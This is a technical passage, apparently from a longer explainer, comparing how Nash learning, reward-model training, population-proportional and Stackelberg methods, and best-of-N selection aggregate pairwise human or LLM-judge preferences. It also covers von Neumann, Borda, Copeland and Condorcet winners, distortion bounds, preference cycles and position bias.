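The most serious objection is again that weak options influence the result. B leads only because C is included, and every annotator ranks C below B. Anyone who defends Borda as a measure of broad acceptability therefore has to say which responses an answer should be compared with. In standard training nobody chooses those responses, because the comparisons use whatever the language model wrote.

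## Training a model towards the von Neumann winner

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't score each response separately, so its target doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the comparisons. Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2024. Developers first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. Two language models then play a game in which both answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The goal is a model whose win probability against the opponent it is least likely to beat is as high as possible.

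The game is symmetric, so one model can play both sides. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers approach the solution through self-play, training a model against opponents generated from its own successive versions. Swamy and colleagues proposed another self-play algorithm with the same target, also in 2024.

### Why the solution is the von Neumann winner

For one prompt with finitely many possible responses, a language model is simply a distribution over those responses. If one model draws from w and the other from u, the first wins with probability

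Σ w(i) p(i,j) u(j) = 1/2 + G(w,u)/2,

where G(w,u) is Row's expected gain in the game of the first section. The w that maximises the worst case of the left side also maximises the worst case of G. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, the solution is therefore a von Neumann winner.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves this and extends it to annotators who are indifferent between some responses. The result still holds if indifferent annotators choose at random. If they tend to pick whichever response comes first, developers have to randomise the order of the responses.

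They also tested the result by training Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, to name a favourite colour. Each simulated population supplied 2,048 comparisons. The first population matched the five annotators of the previous section, three of whom ranked the colours blue, red, green and two red, green, blue. Reward-model training produced red almost every time, while Swamy and colleagues' self-play algorithm produced blue, the Condorcet winner. Both methods produced blue when green was removed. When the preferences formed a symmetric cycle, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, while reward-model training settled on green, an arbitrary choice. These results fit the theory, but choosing among three colours is much easier than open-ended writing.

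### What a penalty towards the base model changes

In practice, developers usually penalise both players for moving away from the base model, as they do in reward-model training. Suppose each player pays 1/β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. The game then has a single equilibrium, which Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write as a fixed point. In the notation of the previous section, it is

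new probability of i ∝ base probability of i × e^(β W(i)),

where W(i) is the probability that i beats a response drawn from the new distribution itself. W(i) takes the place of the reward score.

A Condorcet winner no longer gets all the probability. The exponential factor is positive for any finite β, so every response the base model can produce keeps some probability. W(i) lies between 0 and 1, so training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^β. A Condorcet winner that the base model almost never writes may therefore stay rare.

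The next table gives the equilibrium for the same five annotators, with A, B and C in place of blue, red and green. The base model produces all three responses equally often.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 37.2% | 27.0% |
| 5 | 49.3% | 39.5% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 64.3% | 30.6% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 82.8% | 14.6% | 2.6% |

At β = 1, the Borda winner, B, is still slightly more common than A. A strong penalty keeps the new model close to the base model, so W(i) is close to a Borda score with the base model's responses as opponents. B loses its lead at a β of about 2.3, when C's share falls below a fifth, the threshold from the previous section. Even at β = 10, the mixture is not a von Neumann winner, because A beats it 53.6 per cent of the time.

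### How much average utility each rule can lose

A high win rate doesn't show how much people benefit from a response, so *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the rules by average utility. In each population, a rule has a ratio of the highest average utility of any response to the average utility of the response it chooses. The rule's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always chooses a response with the highest average utility.

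Their main assumptions are:

- Each annotator has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response to a single prompt.
- An annotator prefers i to j with probability σ(η(u(i) − u(j))), where σ is the logistic function and u gives that annotator's utilities.
- The two responses in each comparison come independently from a fixed distribution that includes every response.
- The number of annotators is unlimited.

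The parameter η measures how closely an annotator's choices follow utilities. If one response has utility 1 and another has utility 0, the annotator picks the first 73 per cent of the time at η = 1 and 99.3 per cent of the time at η = 5.

| η | von Neumann winner's distortion | upper bound on Borda's distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 100 |

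The von Neumann winner's distortion is close to η/2 when η is large. The Borda winner's is at least about η and at most of order η², and its exact growth rate is unknown.

The proof for the von Neumann winner is short. Write U(i) for the average utility of response i. The curve σ(ηt) has its steepest slope, η/4, at t = 0, and an average slope of σ(η) − 1/2 between t = 0 and t = 1. Writing this average slope as ηℓ, Gölz and colleagues show that

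p(i,j) − 1/2 ≤ η [U(i)/4 − ℓ U(j)].

Let x be the response with the highest average utility. The von Neumann winner w beats or ties x, so averaging the inequality over w gives 0 ≤ U(w)/4 − ℓ U(x). The ratio U(x)/U(w) is therefore at most

1/(4ℓ) = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

The Borda winner may lose to x. We know only that its score against the field is at least 1/2 and at least as high as x's. The proof for Borda has to use the inequality once for each of these facts, and the resulting bound is the square of the other bound.

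No rule can beat the von Neumann winner's bound when each annotator gives only one comparison. Suppose that η is 10, and that 4.8 per cent of annotators value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every pair of responses ties. The special response has five times the average utility of any other, but no rule can identify it from the comparisons. With many responses, a random guess will almost always miss it.

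Several comparisons from each annotator could reveal who belongs to the minority. Even then, the same bound applies to any rule that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to all the others. Both Borda and the von Neumann winner satisfy this condition.

### Why Borda can do worse

Borda can choose badly when most comparisons involve an opponent that hides the difference between two responses. Suppose η is 20 and there are three groups of annotators with these utilities:

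| share of annotators | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 8% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 84% | 0 | 0.012 | 0 |
| average utility | 0.144 | 0.010 | 0.080 |

A has the highest average utility. It beats B with probability 0.530 and C with probability 0.501, so it is the Condorcet winner and the only von Neumann winner. B beats C with probability 0.510. If C makes up 80 per cent of opponents and A and B make up 10 per cent each, B narrowly has the highest Borda score, even though A's average utility is 14 times B's. At η = 20, the von Neumann winner has a distortion of 10, so it can never do this badly.

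The problem comes from the first group, whose members value A far more than B but nearly always prefer C to either. Their comparisons with C therefore reveal almost nothing about the difference between A and B. Direct comparisons of A and B would reveal it, but they are rare.

Distortion describes only the worst-case population, and Borda does better in some others. If the five annotators value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, the Borda winner, B, has an average utility of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for A. The bounds are therefore a reason to prefer the von Neumann winner when developers know little about the annotators' utilities, but they don't show that it usually serves people better.

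The two methods differ more when developers limit how far the model can move from the base model. Gölz and colleagues prove that reward-model training can then have a distortion that grows exponentially with η, while Nash learning keeps its earlier bound relative to the best model within the limit. In their example, nearly all comparisons involve a response that the base model almost never writes. Fitting those comparisons causes the reward model to rank the other two responses, which the language model can realistically produce, in the wrong order.

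This exponential result requires the responses in the data to differ greatly from the base model's. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two distributions match. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues view reward-model training more favourably. They analyse a version that clips the rewards and call the method "a decent utilitarian aligner".

### When the equilibrium has to randomise

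Without ties or a penalty, the equilibrium has to randomise exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues study how often that happens, assuming that each annotator ranks n responses by repeatedly picking the next one from those that remain, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. If the number of annotators is fixed at three or more and the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as n grows. It falls roughly as 1/√n with three annotators and almost as fast as 1/n with many.

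Liu and colleagues conclude that Nash learning will usually preserve a variety of answers, but this depends on having few annotators and many responses. Under their assumptions, the whole population's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so if a single response has the largest weight, it is the population's Condorcet winner. Cycles appear because a small panel of annotators represents that population imperfectly. A model that randomises among the responses may therefore preserve sampling noise rather than minority opinion.

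### Giving minorities a share

When there is a Condorcet winner, Nash learning without a penalty ignores minorities as completely as reward-model training does, even if the majority is only 51 per cent. A penalty reduces this effect. For example, if there are two responses and the base model produces both equally often, the response preferred by 51 per cent makes up 52.5 per cent of outputs at β = 10 and 73 per cent at β = 100.

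Kim and colleagues propose population-proportional alignment, which aims to give each response a probability close to the share of annotators who rank it first. Pairwise data limit these shares but don't determine them. Let u(i) be response i's lowest win probability against any rival. Everyone who ranks i first prefers it to every rival, so their share can't exceed u(i). The method gives each response a probability proportional to u(i). For the five annotators, u is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, which equal their shares of first choices.

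Any rule that guarantees every group some probability must sometimes give a Condorcet winner a probability below 1. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter s, which makes the probabilities proportional to u(i)e^(s u(i)). As s grows, the probability of the response with the highest u(i) approaches 1. That response is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. To measure proportionality, they divided each film's probability by the share of people who ranked it first and took the lowest ratio. This was 0 for both reward-model training and Nash learning, and 0.49 for the new method at s = 0. But the new method won only 60 per cent of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, against 77 per cent for Nash learning and 78 per cent for reward-model training. This measure is the Borda score, which gives reward-model training an advantage.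 The new method was harder to manipulate. When the people who ranked a film first misreported their other preferences, its probability rose on average by 6.1 percentage points under reward-model training, 1.2 points under Nash learning and less than 0.1 points under the new method at s = 1.

The language-model tests compared the method only with direct preference optimisation, so they don't show how it performs against Nash learning. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, another open-weight model, on three tasks. The win rates in the table are against the original model.

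| task | win rate, s = 0 | win rate, direct preference optimisation | lowest ratio, s = 0 | lowest ratio, direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| favourite colour | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| level of expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| writing style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The method gained most on writing style, where it lowered the win rate by less than a percentage point. Giving answers a proportional share of probability makes sense there, because different styles can suit different people. It is harder to defend if a few annotators rank an abusive answer first, since that answer would also get some probability.

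### A consistent first answer

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) object in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that random answers are undesirable when users need consistency. In their alternative, one model, the Leader, answers first, and a second, the Follower, sees that answer and tries to improve on it. The Leader gains nothing by randomising, because the Follower responds to the actual answer. Without a penalty, the Leader gives the response with the best worst-case win probability, which population-proportional alignment also favours as s grows.

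The methods can all give different results. Suppose 40 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, 35 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. The table shows each method's output without a penalty, assuming the reward model is trained on equally many comparisons of each pair.

| method | A | B | C | worst-case win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward-model training | 0% | 100% | 0% | 35% |
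| Nash learning | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| population-proportional, s = 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 47% |
| Stackelberg Leader | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The Leader is consistent, but 60 per cent of annotators prefer C to A. The Follower would offer C next, then B if the user asked again. This helps a user who rejects answers until a good one appears. If the three groups were equal in size, a user would see their favourite within two answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for independent draws from the von Neumann winner. Within three answers, the figures are 100 and 70 per cent.

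Pásztor and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a preference model fitted to human ratings of chatbot answers. The Leader was level with a Nash-trained model, winning 50.3 per cent of comparisons. The Follower's revised answers beat the Nash-trained model's answers 59.4 per cent of the time and the Leader's first answers 60.5 per cent of the time. Producing a second answer explains only part of this advantage, because when the Nash-trained model revised its own answers, the revisions beat the originals only 49.3 per cent of the time.

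A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter model and did not include a Nash-trained model for comparison. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as judge, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.8 per cent to 35.0 for the Leader and 44.6 for the Follower. But the Follower became worse at following precise instructions. Its accuracy on the IFEval benchmark fell from the starting model's 67.5 per cent to 61.9, while the Leader's rose to 71.7.

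Stackelberg learning still requires judging responses in pairs. A reward model can score ten responses in ten evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes 45. Comparing each response with only a few sampled opponents takes fewer evaluations but makes the estimated win rates noisier. Pásztor and colleagues say that simultaneous play can also slow convergence, because each player has to learn against an opponent that keeps changing. Their method makes the Follower's task easier by showing it the answer it has to beat, but every revised answer requires a second generation.

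## Choosing one answer from 64 samples

Best-of-N selection improves a language model's output without retraining the model. A developer samples N answers to one prompt and returns the best. Usually a reward model scores each answer separately, and the highest-scoring answer wins. As N grows, this method increasingly favours answers that the reward model overrates, so the winning score keeps rising while real quality may fall.

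Developers can instead have a preference model compare the answers in pairs, which gives an N-by-N preference matrix. They then have to decide which of the four winners to return. They don't face this choice with a reward model, because under Bradley–Terry the highest-scoring answer wins by all four definitions.

### How many comparisons each winner needs

Sixty-four answers form 2,016 pairs. The table assumes that the preference model always returns the same probability for a given pair.

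| winner | method | comparisons for N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | hold a knockout, then compare the survivor with the answers it has not met | 120 |
| Copeland | compare every pair and count each answer's wins | 2,016 |
| Borda | compare every pair and average each answer's win probabilities | 2,016 |
| von Neumann | compare every pair and solve the linear program | 2,016 |

A knockout among 64 answers takes 63 matches because each match eliminates one answer. If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins the knockout because it never loses. The survivor has met six opponents, and comparing it with the other 57 shows whether it is a Condorcet winner. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) skips this check. It compares the best answer so far with the next one on the list and keeps the winner, which takes N − 1 comparisons for N answers. If there is no Condorcet winner, the result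 can depend on the order of the list.

Estimating the Borda scores from eight random opponents per answer would take 512 comparisons, and a reward model needs only 64 evaluations.

Comparing every pair of answers isn't always worthwhile. Suppose some answers are acceptable and the rest are not, and the preference model picks the acceptable one whenever it compares one of each. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that every Copeland winner is then acceptable. If there are B unacceptable answers, each acceptable one beats all B of them, while an unacceptable one can beat at most the other B − 1, so the result holds even if there are cycles among the acceptable answers.

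A knockout gives the same guarantee with 63 comparisons, because an acceptable answer can lose only to another acceptable one. The von Neumann winner also has the guarantee, since its support lies within the top cycle, which here contains only acceptable answers. Borda lacks the guarantee, because in the earlier matrix, where option 1 narrowly beats both rivals, it picks option 2 even if only option 1 is acceptable.

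*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses knockouts to choose among eight solutions. Several copies of a language model judge each match, each prompted to consider a different aspect, such as logic or factual accuracy, and the majority decides. On 300 chess problems that ask for a legal move, the knockout chose a correct answer from GPT-5.2's samples 70.0 per cent of the time. Comparing all 28 pairs and choosing the Copeland winner did only slightly better. Changing the judges' questions had a larger effect, with accuracy falling to 61.7 per cent when five repetitions of "which solution is better?" replaced the separate aspects.

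### Equilibrium selection on three datasets

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, tested selection by the von Neumann winner, which they call Best-of-Nash. Their method works as follows:

- Sample N answers from a base model.
- Ask a preference model for the win probability of each pair.
- Solve the linear program and draw the final answer from the resulting distribution.

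They also tested a faster approximation, Nash Mirror Descent. It starts with equal weights, repeatedly moves weight towards answers that do well against the current mixture, and then averages the mixtures from all rounds. It needs the same comparisons but avoids the linear program, whose running time grows roughly as N to the power 3.5.

The main experiment used 100 prompts from each of three datasets: TLDR for summarisation, HelpSteer2 for general helpfulness and UltraFeedback for following instructions. The base model, LLaMA3-SFT, and the preference model, LLaMA3-PM, each have 8 billion parameters. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged each selected answer against a reference answer from the dataset. It compared each pair in both orders, and a win or loss counted only if the two verdicts agreed. Otherwise the result was a draw, worth half a win.

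| expected win rate, N = 64 | TLDR | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model, no selection | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Borda winner | 72.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| von Neumann winner | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

The von Neumann winner is guaranteed at least half only against the 64 sampled answers, as judged by the preference model. Its 48.8 per cent on UltraFeedback is against the reference answer, which isn't one of the 64, so the result doesn't contradict the guarantee.

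On TLDR, selection roughly matched a version of the base model that developers had fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation. Replacing LLaMA3-PM with PairRM, a preference model one twentieth of its size, made little difference. In another test, with a base model of 0.6 billion parameters and HelpSteer2 prompts, selection raised the win rate from 34.2 to 50.5 per cent. Fine-tuning the same model towards an equilibrium raised it to only 41.5 per cent. However, the fine-tuning made only one pass through the data, and selection has to generate 64 answers to every new prompt.

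The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't explain these results. Let ε be the preference model's typical error (the root mean square over pairs of sampled answers), and let C be one divided by the probability of the rarest answer the base model can give. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no opponent has an expected margin above 3εC over the selected mixture if N is at least 4C ln(2/ε). With N = 64 and ε = 0.1, C can be at most 5.3, so the guarantee applies only if the base model has at most five possible answers to the prompt, and a real model has vastly more.

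### Separating the pairwise model from the equilibrium

Borda selection, which doesn't require computing an equilibrium, achieved 91 per cent of the equilibrium's gain over the base model on TLDR, 96 per cent on HelpSteer2 and 88 per cent on UltraFeedback.

Hosseini and colleagues looked for the reason and found that the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner in 73.8 per cent of the 64-answer subsamples. In those cases, the same answer wins under all four definitions. The remaining 26.2 per cent include subsamples without a Condorcet winner and may also include some whose Condorcet winner was not the Borda winner. The overlap is greater than among the search rankers, where the Borda winner was a Copeland winner only 51 per cent of the time.

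If the 73.8 per cent applies to each dataset, all the differences between Borda and the equilibrium come from about a quarter of the subsamples. The overall advantages of 1.0, 0.9 and 3.1 percentage points would then be about 4, 3 and 12 points within that quarter. If two methods differ on only 26 of 100 prompts and each prompt gets one verdict, the overall difference has a standard error of two or three points. The researchers evidently averaged several runs per prompt, which would reduce the error, but they report no error bars, so the advantages on TLDR and HelpSteer2 could easily be noise.

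Hosseini and colleagues argue that the agreement is a property of the data and doesn't make the equilibrium redundant, because Borda offers no guarantee in the other cases. They are right about the worst case, but developers can use the same property to avoid most of the comparisons. They could first check for a Condorcet winner, which takes 120 comparisons, and fill in the rest of the matrix only if there is none. Since at least 73.8 per cent of cases have a Condorcet winner, the average would be at most 617 comparisons, under a third of the full 2,016.

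A further experiment compared equilibrium selection with ordinary best-of-N. The researchers trained a reward model and a preference model on the same HelpSteer2 data, both starting from Qwen3-4B, then selected from 128 answers to each prompt. In comparisons with the answer people had preferred, the base model won 47.0 per cent, reward-based selection 64.0 per cent, and equilibrium selection 68.0 per cent.

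The 4-point advantage combines two changes, since the equilibrium method used a pairwise model instead of a scalar reward and a mixture instead of the highest-scoring answer. Borda selection from the same pairwise matrix would have separated their effects, but the experiment didn't include it. If the equilibrium added only 0.9 points over Borda, as in the main HelpSteer2 experiment, about three of the four points would come from the pairwise model. The total is also uncertain, because with 100 prompts and one verdict each, its standard error would be about five points.

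A pairwise model could help even if preferences contain no cycles, because it processes both answers together and can use the differences between them. Guan and Du found some evidence for this. With the same aspects and judge, comparing GPT-5.2's chess solutions in pairs gave 70.0 per cent accuracy, while approving or rejecting each one separately gave 62.0 per cent. This gap overstates the advantage over a reward model, because a reward model gives a finer score than a yes or no.

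### Cycles in language models' judgments

The equilibrium can improve on a single answer only if the cycles in the matrix reflect real preferences. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would also make about a quarter of all triples cyclic, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked two older models to compare answers from other language models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive in 4.0 per cent of cases when the three models being judged differed clearly in quality, and in 8.5 per cent when all three were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, the rate was 21 to 23 per cent however similar the models were, close to the rate expected from choosing at random.

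GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 language models contained no cycles when averaged over all prompts. This is reassuring for leaderboards but less so for best-of-N selection, which chooses an answer to a single prompt and so can't average over prompts. Samples from one model are also likely to be close in quality, and GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when quality was similar.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When judging coherence, the models produced cycles in only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of triples, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle. Sixty-four answers form 41,664 triples, so even a rate of 0.8 per cent would mean about 330 cycles, and nearly every matrix of that size will contain some. Cycles affect the von Neumann winner only if they involve the strongest answers, which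 is why so many subsamples can still have a Condorcet winner.

Gupta and Kumar also tried removing the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but this didn't consistently improve agreement with human rankings. For all four judges, rankings by win rate, Bradley–Terry score and Copeland score agreed equally well with the human ranking.

Other studies report very different rates because they treat ties differently. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 68 per cent of answers belonged to non-transitive groups when Qwen2.5-Max was the judge, and about 81 per cent with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. It counted a pair as tied if the verdict changed with the order of the answers. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, this method puts all three in a non-transitive group, even though there is no cycle of wins.

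Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, separated strict cycles from violations of transitivity that involve ties. Six models compared school texts and student essays in both orders. The rate of strict cycles rounded to 0.0 per cent for every model on both datasets. In nearly all the violations, A tied with B and B with C, but A and C did not tie. We would expect this from a judge that can't detect small differences, even if it has a single scale of quality. *TrustJudge* (2025) also traces violations to ambiguous ties, and reduces the violations by using the judge's probabilities in place of its verdicts.

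### How position bias creates false cycles

Many language models favour whichever answer they see first, or whichever they see second. This position bias can create a cycle when the judge's underlying preferences have none. Suppose that answers 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 0, 0.15 and 0.30, and that the judge adds 0.20 to the answer it sees first. If the lower-numbered answer always comes first, the results are:

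- answer 1 beats answer 2, by 0.20 to 0.15;
- answer 2 beats answer 3, by 0.35 to 0.30;
- answer 3 beats answer 1, by 0.30 to 0.20.

With logistic win probabilities, the von Neumann winner assigns probability 1/2 to answer 2 and only 1/4 to answer 3, the best answer. Borda still picks answer 3, but narrowly, with a score of 0.506.

Asking about each pair in both orders solves this. If answer A's true score exceeds answer B's by d, and the position bias is b, the log-odds for A are d + b in one order and d − b in the other. Their average is d, and half their difference is b. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate d and b, and points out that one order alone can't separate them. Averaging A's win probabilities over the two orders also puts A above 1/2 whenever it is the better answer.

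In the experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, only the final judge compared answers in both orders. The selection algorithm queries the preference model once per pair and subtracts the result from 1 to get the reverse entry. Any position bias in the preference model would therefore enter the matrix, and some of its cycles may be false.

Position bias also affects Borda scores. If the earlier sample always comes first, the first of 64 answers has the favoured position in all 63 of its comparisons, and the last answer never has it. When the answers are close in quality, a bias of 0.20 raises the first answer's Borda score by about 0.05 and lowers the last answer's by the same amount.

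Position bias explains only part of the inconsistency. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found 17 to 44 per cent fewer non-transitive cases when they averaged over both orders of each pair than when they used a random order. Some cases remained even among prompts where the order never changed a verdict. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order changed at least one verdict on over 96 per cent of prompts, and averaging slightly increased non-transitivity. Averaging left many of its win probabilities near 1/2, where small errors decide the winner.

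### How many comparisons a 0.51 win needs

Repeating a comparison can show which answer really wins, as long as the verdicts vary independently. The next table gives the approximate number of repetitions needed for the majority verdict to be right 95 per cent of the time.

| true win probability | comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 65 |
| 0.55 | 270 |
| 0.51 | 6,800 |

After 100 comparisons, the majority favours the true winner of a 51–49 pair only about 58 per cent of the time, excluding exact ties. If a Condorcet winner beats each of its 63 rivals with probability 0.51, we would need about 25,000 comparisons per pair, or 1.6 million in total, to be 95 per cent sure of all 63 results together.

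Asking a language model judge the same question again often doesn't help. A judge that always picks its most probable verdict will usually repeat it. Guan and Du found that asking five times instead of once raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on GPT-5.2's answers to mathematics, general-knowledge and chess-legality questions. They suggest the five verdicts share the same errors.

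A preference model that returns 0.51 directly has no sampling noise to average away, but its estimate may still be wrong. If its errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 and we know nothing else about the pair, the chance that the true probability is above 1/2 is again about 58 per cent. Hosseini and colleagues use such near-ties to prove that no selection method can do much better than theirs in the worst case. In their construction, one answer narrowly beats all the others in the estimated matrix. The true matrix could be one in which this answer is the best or one in which a rival narrowly beats it. The estimates are equally accurate in both cases, so no selection method can use them to determine which matrix is true.

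### How each winner handles near-ties

Compared with a tie, a 0.99 win raises an answer's Borda score 49 times as much as a 0.51 win does, but each adds one to its Copeland count.

Suppose 64 answers are equally good and a judge compares each pair 100 times. By chance, the apparent Copeland winner will beat about 41 of its 63 rivals, which looks like a clear lead. The highest Borda score will be only about 0.515, which shows that the answers are nearly equal. More comparisons would bring the Borda scores closer together but would hardly change the Copeland counts.

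Near-ties can also decide the winner when one answer is much stronger than the rest. Suppose that the 64 answers are X, Y, U, V and 60 others, with these results:

- Y beats X with probability 0.95 and each of the 60 others with probability 0.90.
- U and V each beat Y with probability 0.51.
- X beats every answer except Y with probability 0.51.
- All other pairs tie.

| | wins | Borda score | von Neumann weight |
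|---|---|---|---|
| X | 62 | 0.503 | 2% |
| Y | 61 | 0.888 | 2% |
| U and V | 1 each | 0.500 each | 96% together |
| each of the others | 0 | 0.493 | 0 |

Copeland picks X because of 62 wins that could all be noise. The von Neumann winner nearly always returns U or V, which are ordinary answers except for their narrow wins over Y. Only Borda picks Y. Raising Y's win probability against U and V from 0.49 to 0.51 would change only 2 of the 2,016 results, but it would make Y the Condorcet winner, and all four definitions would then pick Y.

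The mistake is small by the standard that defines the equilibrium, a win rate of at least 1/2 against every answer. If Y really beats U and V with probability 0.51, the old mixture still wins 48.1 per cent of its comparisons with Y. In general, if every entry in the matrix is within ε of its true value, the mixture computed from it wins at least 1/2 − ε of its comparisons with any answer. The answer with the highest estimated Borda score has a true score within 2ε of the highest true score. Copeland scores have no similar bound, since an answer estimated to beat every other with probability 0.51 may really beat each with probability 0.49, which would turn all its wins into losses.

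Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little harm to a ranking because the two texts are nearly equal. This holds for Borda and Bradley–Terry scores, but not for the von Neumann winner in the example. Errors in Y's comparisons with U and V keep Y out of the von Neumann winner, although Y does far better than U or V against the other answers.

Treating results close to 1/2 as ties helps Copeland. If every probability from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a tie, X has no wins left and Y has 61. This doesn't fully solve the problem for the equilibrium, because U now ties with every other answer, so always returning U is a von Neumann winner, just as always returning Y is. Developers would need a further rule, such as choosing the unbeaten answer with the highest Borda score.

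Borda is the most stable of the four here, but its scores still depend on how many weak answers and near-duplicates the model produces. Borda would also be the wrong choice if U and V really are better and won only narrowly because the judge could barely detect the difference. Having a stronger judge compare U and V each with Y, in both orders, would be more useful than repeating all 2,016 comparisons.
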